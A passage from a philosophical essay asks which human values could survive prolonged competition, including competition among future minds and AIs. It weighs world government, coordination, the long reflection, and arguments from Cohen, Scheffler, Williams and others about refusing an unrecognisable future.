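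Hanson's best reply is that people can give up some values to save others, and may lose them all if they insist on keeping every one. In 2026 he advised people to mix practices that support whatever they love into a way of life that is adaptive as a whole. Scholars, for example, could marry earlier and have more children, and still go on arguing about everything.

A compromise can also promote a value when people keep only part of the value itself. Suppose strict followers keep the whole of a practice, while moderate followers keep half of it and grow in number one percentage point a year faster. If the two groups start at the same size, moderates will outnumber strict followers two to one after 69 years, so each group will carry the same amount of the practice in total. After 500 years, the moderates will carry about 74 times as much as the strict followers. Anyone who wants as much of the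 practice in the world as possible should prefer the moderates, provided they don't keep halving it.

The calculation makes sense only for values that people can keep in part and want to spread. Philosophers distinguish between *promoting* a value, which means bringing about more of it, and *honouring* it, which means acting on it oneself. Someone who promotes peace might fight one war to prevent two others, while someone who honours it won't fight at all. Open inquiry could still be worth a good deal if research were free except on a few forbidden subjects. Nunuku's law would be worth much less if it let people kill when they thought they had to, because nearly everyone else already follows that rule.

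## What would unchecked competition preserve, and can it be checked?

Scholars who marry earlier to save open inquiry are betting that it will survive competition. Anyone who gives up some values to keep others needs to know which values could survive prolonged competition, and whether people could stop that competition if the values they want to keep would not.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned the assumption that evolution leads to richer and better forms of life. The assumption is easy to make because evolution began with simple cells and has produced us. Bostrom described two scenarios in which life keeps getting more complex and intelligent while everything we care about disappears from it. He presented both as possibilities rather than forecasts.

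In the first scenario, people can run minds on computers, and firms sell mental skills as separate programs. A woman rents an arithmetic program for her accounts because it is cheaper and quicker than doing sums in her head. Later she rents a program for language, and then one that examines her goals and makes her decisions. Each choice is sensible, and people who refuse to buy fall behind. But suppose none of these programs is conscious, and her own consciousness depended on the parts she has replaced. Then at some point no one is left to benefit, even though trade and research carry on, perhaps better than before.

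Unchecked competition could eliminate conscious beings only if intelligent work doesn't require consciousness, and nobody knows whether it does. If a system must be conscious to run a business, selecting for systems that run businesses well will preserve consciousness.

In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Suppose it costs 90 a day to run a mind, and a mind that works all day earns 100. One that spends a fifth of the day on music earns 80 and cannot cover its costs. If people can copy minds cheaply, they will copy the full-time workers until a full day's wage falls almost to 90, and then a mind cannot afford even a short break. Bostrom suggests that the fittest way of life might be constant, intense, repetitive drudgery.

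People already compete, yet they still sing and tell jokes. Bostrom's explanation is that these activities once gave people a competitive advantage. Singing and wit may have shown possible mates and allies that a person was healthy and clever, and they were hard to fake. An employer who could inspect a mind directly would not need these signals.

Every serious competitor needs memory, planning and some way to discover new things, so we can expect those abilities to last in some form. No such need protects particular things that people love, such as string quartets, the Welsh language or evenings with old friends.

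Competition has protected some things people love, but only while those things were useful to powerful competitors. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to grow. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks that if states could grow without their citizens' work, those that still gave people a real say would probably be at a disadvantage. He also gave clickbait as a smaller, present-day example. The people who make it know what they are making, and many viewers regret watching it, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses viewers.

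### Spiegelman's experiment

A famous experiment shows how quickly selection can discard things. Kaj Sotala describes it in *Technology will destroy human nature*. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus on a dish with the raw materials for making more of it. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, let them multiply, and repeated this many times. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. Sotala reports that after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases, the units of its code, to 220. (Spiegelman's own 1967 paper gives a smaller loss, 83 per cent by the 74th transfer, which would leave several hundred bases. The lower figure probably comes from a later experiment.)

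The virus normally infects bacteria, and its RNA carries instructions for a protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. Spiegelman supplied the enzyme and moved the strands himself, so the strands no longer needed these instructions, and the extra length made them slower to copy. If copying time is proportional to length, a strand of 900 bases can double five times in the time it takes one of 4,500 bases to double once, so one short strand becomes 32 while one long strand becomes two.

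Sotala fears that technology will do to people what the dish did to the RNA. Human traits are worth having under certain constraints, for example that minds are separate and can't be copied, and that people can't rewrite their own desires. As each constraint disappears, people who drop the traits it supported can outcompete those who keep them. He also mentions fish in dark caves, which lose their sight because growing eyes wastes energy.

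The analogy supports only the conclusion that selection can quickly remove something essential once the environment stops rewarding it. Spiegelman's dish was an unusually easy environment. The winning strands could not have infected a bacterium, and they lasted only because a biologist supplied what they needed. Competitors in an economy have to find their own energy and deal with one another.

Selection among molecules can also produce variety. In 2022 Ryo Mizuuchi, Taro Furubayashi and Norikazu Ichihashi described an experiment with RNA that carried the gene for its own copying enzyme. Over many transfers, the RNA diversified into hosts and parasites. Five lineages coexisted at the end, and at least one helped all the others replicate. But nothing in either experiment was valuable for its own sake, so neither can show whether selection would keep the things we value.

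One danger on Sotala's list is that people will reprogram themselves to be permanently satisfied and do hardly anything else. Selection would work against this, because such people would be very easy to outcompete. But that doesn't mean selection would preserve a life between bliss and drudgery.

### Did competition make us kind?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the optimists' case in a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He was replying to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which uses the name of an ancient god for uncoordinated competition. Alexander feared that anyone who sacrifices something good for power gains on everyone who doesn't, until nothing good remains. Millidge was asking about competition among large numbers of AIs, but most of his argument concerns competition in general. He asks how fierce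 competition could have produced creatures like us if it destroys all values.

Millidge begins with plankton. Thousands of species coexist, though they compete for light in water that is much the same everywhere and we might expect the best one to replace all the others. Ecologists have called this the paradox of the plankton since 1961. One of his explanations is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a trait's advantage depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others gain by evolving to eat, infect or avoid it, and its advantage shrinks. He compares this to people banding together against someone who is taking over.

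Millidge explains human values similarly. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight each other, so selection favoured affection and loyalty. Cheats can exploit helpful people, so selection also favoured anger at cheats. Societies later developed ideas such as duty, honour and justice, which also support cooperation. Millidge thinks that play and curiosity evolved because they make animals explore, and notes that many other mammals have similar drives. If competition keeps producing these drives, our values may be less peculiar to us than we fear.

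A standard example from game theory shows when cooperation pays. Two people meet repeatedly. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5. After being cheated, a person never cooperates with the cheat again. If w is the chance after each meeting that they will meet again, the expected totals are

cooperate always: 3 / (1 − w)

cheat always: 5 + w / (1 − w)

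When w is 0.9, cooperating brings 30 and cheating 14. When w is 0.3, cooperating brings about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. The totals are equal when w is 0.5.

Cooperation therefore depends on circumstances. Millidge writes that the parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, good communication, and memories long enough for reputations to matter. He adds that people need rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because they can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. Future competitors might not meet these conditions. Some might calculate well enough not to need rules, and one might become stronger than all the others combined. The Moriori had already faced unequal power, since their invaders had little to fear from people who would not fight.

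One of Millidge's readers objected that competition might preserve friendly behaviour while friendship as a final value disappeared. People who are friendly only because it benefits them will drop their friends when it no longer does, even if the friendliness has become a habit. Another reader observed that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third pointed out that people have mostly been good to others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

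In a reply that appears to be his, Millidge conceded that competition does not always produce goodness, but said that it can and that it did in human evolution. He also conceded that future cooperation need not include humans or resemble what we think of as good.

That seems the right conclusion from his evidence. Human evolution disproves the claim that competition always destroys everything of value. But it is only one case, and the people judging it are its products, so their approval is weak evidence for the same reason as in the gladness test.

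### Variety and legacies

Hanson is optimistic for other reasons. He argues that a larger economy supports more variety, because even small minorities are then numerous enough to be worth serving. Suppose a harpsichord workshop needs 50 orders a year, and one person in 100,000 orders a harpsichord each year. A country of a million people would provide 10 orders, too few for a workshop, but a country of ten million would provide 100, enough for two. If the world's population grew a thousandfold and the share of people buying harpsichords fell by 99%, there would still be ten times as many buyers.

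But these people need spare money. In Bostrom's second scenario, wages barely cover the cost of staying alive, so nobody buys harpsichords, however large the economy gets.

Hanson also expects our descendants to inherit a lot from us, because complex systems grow out of older ones, and parts that everything else relies on are hard to replace. Our hours have sixty minutes because the Babylonians counted in sixties. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code after more than three billion years of competition. Even arbitrary features can survive if enough depends on them. But the features that last this way need not be ones people love, since we kept the Babylonians' sixty minutes but stopped worshipping their gods.

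How much of what we value would survive is partly an empirical question. Carlsmith says that to assess Alexander's story, we would need to know how uncompetitive different kinds of goodness are. A habit of kindness that costs a thousandth of one's income might last a long time among rivals who also waste a little, but one that costs a fifth probably would not.

Carlsmith also asks whether people who would welcome any winner of the competition would still welcome one that put people in prison camps and ovens along the way. He adds that physics will eventually leave little but empty space, so someone who only wants to be on the winning side should work to bring about empty space.

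### Three ways to stop competition

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, which almost no one would have chosen. They are a world government, strong coordination between many parties, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

He warns against inferring too much from the present, when many inefficient practices survive. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though it is generally safer. Such practices survive partly because people today have far more wealth than they need to stay alive. If the available resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology is also changing too fast for selection to favor the institutions that suit it. If technology stopped changing, selection could catch up.

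A world government could ban practices that are profitable but harmful. It might grow out of existing international bodies, but these have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that tries to build a bomb, but it can't use force. One country might instead conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 to about 15 per cent of the world economy, and a similar jump by a country that already had 15 per cent could leave it with nearly all of the world economy. A new religion or ideology might also unite the world. Someone in 600 AD guessing who might come to rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persians and the Byzantines, but not of Islam.

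However, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

Separate parties can also coordinate without a government over them. Assadi's example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, where overfishing was a problem in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, and each fisher moved along one place every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries have coordinated in a similar way on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

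Competition is harder to restrain when the parties are armed. The United States might not be able to prove that it could strike back after a nuclear attack without showing an enemy how to prevent the retaliation. The parties also may not be able to trust each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed land 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The first country could then use its new land to grow stronger and demand the rest. Governments could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or rivals could jointly build machines to enforce it. But one side could secretly sabotage such a machine. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software that looked suitable for checking nuclear warheads before disarmament but secretly accepted fakes. The winning entry could accept an object containing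 very little nuclear material.

If defence were easy enough, people could ignore their competitors and live as they liked. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. The sea protected the Moriori in the same way, until invaders arrived on a European ship in 1835. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another, but by then competition may already have determined who lives in them.

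Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts these at 60, 70 and 80 per cent gets 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. An optimist who puts each at 20 per cent gets less than 1 per cent. But a world that has failed to form a government may well be one in which coordination is difficult for everybody, so her second and third figures could be too low. If she raises them to 60 and 50 per cent, her answer rises to 6 per cent. All these figures assume that humanity survives long enough for the question to arise.

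The true probability could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. It could also be lower, because the formula assumes that without any of the three conditions, competition will certainly lead somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. If Millidge is right, competition might sometimes lead to a society many of us would have chosen anyway.

### Could values be separated from success?

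Perhaps people can keep their values without stopping competition. A woman who sees that her love of music is holding her back could work as hard as any joyless rival and save the music for later. If everyone did this, competition would still reward skill and effort but would no longer change what people cared about. Assadi mentions a version he traces to Carl Shulman, in which groups compete hard in the short run and turn to their own values once they are safe.

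The plan fails if the competition never ends, because she then spends her whole life working like someone who doesn't care about music. It also fails if her successors stop caring about music. If each generation has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing the love of music on intact, the chance that it survives 1,000 generations in a single line is about 37 per cent. If each generation has only a 99 per cent chance, the chance that it survives that long is about 1 in 23,000.

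Someone who wants her successors to share her exact values can improve the odds by choosing and training them carefully, but that takes time and money. A rival who doesn't mind what his successors value can skip that work. He can also try out new kinds of successor and found distant colonies without worrying that they will come to want something else. Competition would then favour people who care less about passing on their exact values, even if everyone is equally clever and hardworking. There is a limit to this, because someone whose successors are nothing like him has not passed anything on.

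Technology could make it much easier to copy values faithfully. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems might store complicated values without errors and that people could reset the systems if their goals began to drift. Much longer human lives would also mean fewer handovers between generations. If exact copying took almost no effort, a value's survival could become almost independent of whether it helps its holders compete. But a tyrant could use the same methods to preserve his own values, and so could a well-meaning but mistaken generation.

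### Bostrom's world authority

Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. In "The Future of Human Evolution", he argues that if competition is leading to one of his scenarios, coordinated control of evolution may be the only way to avoid it. For example, suppose that people who make time for music earn 90 and people who work full time earn 100. If the two groups are the same size, taxing each full-time worker 5 and giving the money to the musicians leaves everyone with 95, so loving music is no longer a disadvantage.

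A country that refused to collect the tax would grow faster than its neighbours, so the policy has to cover everyone. This is why Bostrom proposes a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, and it could leave most decisions to individuals and local governments.

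Alexander wanted something like Huxley's walled garden, but on a much larger scale. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he calls for a "Gardener over the entire universe" who would protect human values from competition.

A singleton would have to act early, because once joyless workers own nearly everything, they would have no reason to accept a tax that supports musicians. But the earlier people act, the less they know about which values need protection.

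The most obvious danger of central control is oppression. Alexander admits that it risks another Stalin, though Carlsmith thinks he finally accepts much of that risk. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a totalitarian world state could last a very long time. Its people could not see a better way of life in another country, and no rival could overtake it if it fell behind in science and wealth. Avoiding all change might even make it more stable.

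Honest rulers also make mistakes. A country with a bad policy can see its neighbours doing better and copy them, but a world government has no neighbours to copy. Hanson adds that organisations, legal systems and software seem to "rot" as they age. Competition usually replaces a rotten firm with a younger one, but no outside competitor could replace a world government.

Hanson also fears that a civilisation determined to control its values would never leave its own solar system. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, and one across the galaxy takes about 100,000. No government could prevent such distant colonies from changing, so a cautious one would forbid people to leave. Hanson worries that it might keep the ban for a billion years. Millidge similarly argues that a very large mind would have no reason to found a colony if it expected the colony's values to diverge too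 far from its own.

How bad this would be depends on what one values. The galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, so for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, staying at one of them would be close to a total loss. Someone who mainly wants people on Earth to live well might accept the bargain.

Assadi also doubts how much anyone could do to end competition. If competition has shaped history more than decisions have, a decision to end it may not change much either. He thinks encouraging coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government.

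### Waiting before large changes

Some philosophers propose a *long reflection*, in which people would delay the largest changes until they better understand what is worth having. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a research agenda that describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation would work out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. Other suggested lengths range from a few centuries to a million years.

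Even a long delay could waste far less time than a permanent mistake. If the stars will be useful for a billion years, waiting 10,000 years uses up 0.001 per cent of that time, while filling the galaxy with the wrong kind of society could waste nearly all of it.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues for a related kind of delay. It holds that people are not ready to build extremely powerful technologies because they have no workable moral theory, plan badly over long periods and underestimate both problems. They would have to correct these faults first, and they might not succeed.

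Any such delay requires somebody to enforce it, which brings back many of the risks of a world government. The arrangement also has to last. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of collapsing or being taken over, it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 300 years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. A delay of a few centuries is therefore much more realistic than one of a million years.

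Hanson opposes a long reflection, as the title of his post *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) makes clear. His theory of culture suggests one reason, which is that people learn little about a way of life unless somebody tries it. Philosophers in 1700 could have argued for ten thousand years about whether a large country could do without a king and learned less than people did from the next two centuries of republics. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also warns that restrictions on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. A government that has to prevent dangerous inventions may well start to restrict inquiry as well.

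A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks the disagreement is really about values. On this view, Hanson would agree that a long reflection would probably make the future better by present values, but he has no strong interest in that aim. This reading was too simple even in 2021, if Hanson thought then that people learn little from reflection without trial. It fits him even less well now that he wants help to protect open inquiry.

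Supporters of delay could meet part of Hanson's objection by allowing small experiments and forbidding only irreversible ones. A town could try a new form of marriage and later give it up, but nobody can recall a fleet that has left for another star. However, people can't always tell which changes they will be able to reverse. The first families to plant grain could go back to hunting if the harvest failed, but their descendants eventually became too numerous for the available game to feed them all.

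## What grounds are there for refusing a future one would not recognise?

Anyone who wants to stop an irreversible change has to say what is wrong with the world it would lead to. A common answer is "I wouldn't recognise it", which can mean three things.

The future may be *unfamiliar*, so we can't yet tell whether it is good. It may be *repellent at first sight*, so we recoil before we understand it. Or it may be *worthless even on full understanding*, so we would find nothing good in it. A farmer from 1300 who walked into an operating theatre would find the machines unfamiliar and the sight of people cutting open a sleeping woman repellent. If someone explained that she would otherwise die, he would probably think the operation very valuable.

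First reactions are therefore weak evidence. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson and Mowshowitz agree that the world of a billion years from now would repel most people at first. Mowshowitz thinks people would rather have that world's wealth with values closer to their own. Hanson suspects that, given time, people would come to approve of many strange futures they dislike when described abstractly. Some of that approval might be habit, as with Plato's ten years in the modern world.

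People can also object too little. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that having coherent preferences about the distant future is a skill. He compared people who say they don't mind who runs the Earth in a thousand years to a dog, which has no opinion about how it will live a year from now. But the dog has many short-term preferences, and someone could work out from these what would suit it.

Sometimes a person can tell that a future would be worthless without knowing exactly what she values. Grace told Hanson that she would not like a world in which the only thing that happens is a number in a ledger getting bigger. She was fairly sure it would leave out whatever she cares about, though she wasn't sure what that is.

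People can refuse a future by withholding approval, by declining to help bring it about, or by acting to prevent it. An English weaver in 1812 could think that the new factories were making life worse, refuse to work in one, or break the machines at night. Withholding approval requires almost no sacrifice and interferes with nobody. Breaking machines harmed people who wanted the jobs or the cheaper cloth, so the weaver needed a much better reason to do it.

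| If the future is | Withholding approval | Declining to help | Acting to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Sensible until one knows more | Sensible if helping would damage something one values now | Hard to justify, except as a delay while people find out more |
| Repellent at first sight | Sensible if one is ready to think again | Sensible while one is still finding out | Hard to justify, because disgust often fades with knowledge |
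| Worthless even on full understanding | Hard to avoid | Well justified | Justified if the judgement is reliable and the means are acceptable |

A person can also have grounds for refusing a future that is none of these things, even one she admits would be better than the present.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defends one such ground, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Suppose we can either add something worth 5 units without destroying anything, or destroy something worth 5 and replace it with something worth 10. The total rises by 5 either way, so someone who only wants as much value as possible has no preference. Cohen would rather keep what exists and add to it.

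The bias has limits. If it were worth 3 units, for example, he would refuse to swap a thing worth 5 for one worth 7 but would accept one worth 9. He also did not extend it to injustice, which has no value to conserve, so a Greek could not have used it to defend slavery.

A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection that includes the essay, distinguishes Cohen's three reasons. A thing can have personal value because of someone's relation to it, as a ring does for the woman whose mother wore it. It can also have particular value, meaning we care about this very thing and not only about the amount of value in it. A museum that burned a painting because it found a slightly better one would be treating the painting as a mere container for value. Third, Cohen thought we should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit us.

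Critics doubt that we need a special bias to explain such cases. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. A new cathedral has not stood for 800 years, so knocking down an old one to build it may lower total value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) makes a similar argument about Cohen's examples, then describes a case that does support him, at least for people who already share his attitude.

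In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel distinguishes three explanations of why we should preserve valuable things: because they exist, because people value them, or because of how our choice would affect the things themselves. He prefers the last. If we should preserve cathedrals only because living people value them, that reason disappears once nobody alive does. On the other two explanations, successors who felt nothing for cathedrals could still have a reason to keep them, though they might not notice it.

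Cohen's bias supports refusing to help replace existing things, and sometimes protecting them from replacement, even if the resulting future would be neither repellent nor worthless. But it covers only what already exists. Nearly all of today's people, trees and houses will be gone by 2500 whatever anyone does, and nobody is attached yet to their replacements. The bias applies to the distant future only through things that last for centuries, such as languages, universities and religions, and these last partly by changing. Most English speakers today could not read the English of 1000 AD, but few of them think of the change as the destruction of a language.

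### Scheffler on the people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gives a reason to care about what happens after the things we now love are gone. In his 2012 Tanner Lectures, "The Afterlife", he uses "afterlife" to mean the continued lives of other people after one's own death. He tries to learn what we value from attitudes he admits are almost embarrassingly familiar.

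MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture handout *Scheffler's "The Afterlife"* (2019) describes valuing something, in Scheffler's sense, as involving motivation, emotion and deliberation as well as the belief that it is valuable. Someone can believe that the Icelandic sagas are valuable without valuing them himself. If he does value them, a fire in the archive upsets him, and he sees a reason to help pay for repairs. Scheffler thinks that wanting something to last is nearly part of what it means to value it.

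Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Few people would be indifferent. The asteroid would kill people we love, which might explain all our distress, so he adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but people can no longer have children.

Scheffler conjectures that in such a world we would stop valuing much of what we do. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, gives research in science, technology and medicine as examples. A cancer researcher whose work might succeed in fifty years would have nobody to cure. Scheffler suspects that painting and philosophy would suffer too, because they assume an audience. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt were sceptical in their published comments. Frankfurt thought that people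 could go on caring about comfort, pleasure and whatever else they value for its own sake. This disagreement is hard to settle because Scheffler's evidence is mainly how he thinks he and people who share his attitudes would react.

If he is even partly right, many of our projects depend on later people, and often on what those people are like. A future without disease would complete a cancer researcher's work, but a historian's archive would be useless if later people had no curiosity. She therefore has a reason not to help bring about such a future, and a reason to train students who might carry on her work.

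The same reasoning also limits the grounds for refusal. Suppose a composer could choose between a world in which humanity dies out a month after her and one in which it continues for a million years without music. If she chooses the million years, she doesn't think a future without music is as bad as no future. Anyone who calls a strange future worthless should ask whether they would prefer an empty one. They probably wouldn't prefer it to most futures that are merely unfamiliar or repellent.

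### Is refusal just status quo bias?

Cohen and Scheffler both favour what already exists, and psychologists have found that people often prefer an option just because it is the present one. They call this *status quo bias*. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to detect it. Its main example was a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. If someone thinks this would be bad, we can ask whether lowering intelligence would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are implying that the present level is about the best one, and they should explain why.

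*Reversal test*, a page on the forum LessWrong, applies the method to lifespan. Someone who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons to think the present length is the best. The page quotes Bostrom and Ord's rationale that if something could take many values and only a few are best, it would be surprising if the actual value happened to be one of them.

The test can also apply to a change in what people care about. Suppose people give 1 per cent of their income to strangers, and their descendants will give 10 per cent. A critic says he would not recognise such people, because they would take so much from their own families. If he would rather they gave 0.5 per cent than 1, he favours less giving. Otherwise, he must think the best figure is close to 1. If he had started by thinking every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely to be the best, he would have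 seen only a 1 per cent chance that it lay between 0.5 and 1.5, so he needs a reason to think it does.

The critic might answer that the change itself would be disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord offer a further test for such answers, the *double reversal test*. Suppose something is about to reduce giving from 1 per cent to nothing, and a school programme could compensate by raising it one percentage point. The critic supports the programme. Years later the harmful influence disappears, and giving will rise to 2 per cent unless somebody abolishes the programme. If he would let it rise, he should explain why he opposed an increase before.

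These tests work best when the standard for judging the results stays the same, as when we judge a rise in intelligence by whether it makes people healthier or happier. But sometimes the standard itself changes. If the critic values a certain balance between caring for his family and caring for strangers, for its own sake, he will think it worse to give strangers either more or less. It is no coincidence that he prefers the present balance, because he is judging both changes by his present values. Duvenaud said we should expect this peak at the present when we measure by our current values.

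A moral realist can't answer this way, because she thinks the best proportion doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. The critic can answer this way only if people already give what he thinks they should. If he thinks they should give 5 per cent, he has a reason to welcome the rise up to that point.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge posed by their reversal test. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Cohen could reply more bluntly, because he admits to status quo bias but denies that it is a mistake. A mother makes no mistake, for example, when she refuses to exchange her son for a slightly cleverer boy.

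### Williams on the human point of view

A critic may accept that people prefer their own way of life and still call the preference arbitrary. Hanson suspects that much of the fear of strange descendants is partiality of this kind. Bernard Williams answered a similar charge in *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. He was replying to people, especially the philosopher Peter Singer, who hold that giving special weight to human beings is a prejudice like racism.

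Williams denies there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. People who feel insignificant beside the galaxies make the same mistake as people who think the universe has a special interest in us. Someone who puts humans first may only mean that they matter more to us, not that they matter most to the universe.

Williams's critics answer that "she's one of us" is the sort of thing a racist says. Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, they seldom relied on race alone. They added false and self-serving claims about intelligence or character. By contrast, people who hear that there are human beings inside a burning building send for help without first checking whether each one is rational or self-aware.

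Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally, and use this observer to correct our narrow sympathies. Williams thinks that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, and then acted on it would destroy the planet. He thinks we can extend our sympathy to other animals, but we do it as human beings, and we can stay sane only because we are unable to care equally about everything.

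He then imagines visitors from space. In one story they are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live closely with us and make the world more disgusting too. In another they are reasonable, fairly good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities.

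The disgusting visitors offer a future that is repellent at first sight and might stay that way, while the managers offer one that many people might call good even on full understanding. Williams expects that some human beings would collaborate on principle and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", and he argues that the resisters would be making a genuine ethical appeal. If the visitors studied us fairly and concluded that this part of the universe would be better without us, he writes, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He warns the collaborators that people who had given up every loyalty to their own species might then have no way to object.

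Singer and Julian Savulescu were not persuaded. Savulescu complained that Williams ignored how arbitrary species membership is. He also objected that the argument relies on *internalism*, the disputed view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Christopher Grau defends Williams against these objections.

Williams's argument is most useful to people who fear being replaced by something that isn't human, and it could support resistance as well as disapproval. It is much less useful to people who dislike what their great-grandchildren will value, because they will be human too, and "She's one of us" is a reason to take a great-grandchild's side. To use the argument against her, people would have to narrow "us" to those who share present values, and Williams himself warned that loyalty to a group often comes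 with violence and lies about differences.

Hanson also doubts that our descendants would be so alien. In Lantz's paraphrase, he expects both human and artificial descendants to continue our disputes, such as the one between Plato and Aristotle, and to feel them as vividly as we do. Someone on Aristotle's side might then have more allies in a large, strange future than in a small, familiar one. Grace objected that our descendants might gain those resources only by changing so much that people today would see nothing of value in them.

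### Can you hold a value and be content to lose it?

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a value is hardly yours if you are OK with its changing. If he is right, everyone who has values already has a reason to withhold approval from a future that lacks those values, and this reason doesn't depend on a theory of loyalty.

The claim fails for many tastes. A man who drinks coffee every morning may not mind if he prefers tea in ten years. Coffee is good for him only because he likes it, so he loses nothing if he stops liking it. Duvenaud could reply that the man values enjoying his breakfast, and would mind losing that. Grace said much the same about broccoli.

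Duvenaud's claim fits concern for other people much better. Someone who wouldn't mind becoming indifferent to cruelty can't care much about it now, because its victims will suffer whether or not he still cares. If a father said he would be content to stop loving his daughter next year, we would wonder whether he loved her now.

Some cases are less clear. A widow may hope that her grief will fade, though it expresses a love that she would never want to lose. A chess player may spend twenty years on the game and expect to lose interest when she retires, without regretting it, but she might still be sad if everyone forgot how to play. The difference between one person losing interest and everyone doing so also matters for a whole culture, whose members may be happy for any individual to give up a tradition but hate the thought of everyone giving it up.

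Duvenaud's claim also seems to count against people willing to revise their values, such as a judge who cares about fair punishment but would change her idea of it if she heard a good argument. He replies that if someone wants values to progress or evolve, that wish is the value they want to lock in forever, even if many particular values change.

This saves the claim but makes it much weaker. A future that kept only the wish for progress would count as a success for value lock-in, even if it contained nothing else that anyone cares about today. The judge might not want to lock in even that wish, because she could meet a good argument for trusting custom more and reflection less.

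The philosopher Otto Neurath compared our knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can't replace all of them at once. The judge can treat her values the same way. She can leave all of them open to revision and still object when one fades without anybody deciding to replace it.

A narrower version of Duvenaud's claim passes these tests. Except in matters of taste, people hardly value something if they would be content to lose it no matter what caused the loss. This justifies withholding approval from value drift, but not from changes that people would endorse on reflection.

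### From a song to music

People need some idea of what they value before they can refuse to lose it. In Hanson's example, a person who loves a song might value that song, hip hop, music, or anything complex and skilful. This ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether past generations lost their final values. It also makes it hard to tell which futures a person would recognise. If she values only that song, she would find almost every distant future unrecognisable, since few songs last a thousand years. If she values skill and expression in general, she could recognise almost any of them.

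Hanson explains why we can't find the answer just by examining our own choices. In Lantz's paraphrase, we can infer what someone values from what they do, but the answers are clear only for options close to the ones they actually took. A teenager chooses between songs every day, but nobody has had to choose between a galaxy with music and a galaxy with some other art. When Hanson considers such distant choices, he finds he has no strong feelings about them.

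Grace's answer, that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value, is a good reply to the demand for a principle. A woman can love her brother without having a principle for deciding whether she loves him or brothers in general, and the offer of another brother would not console her. Cohen would agree. Moving from the song to the genre means valuing the song only for something more general that it contains, and people who love the song need not accept that.

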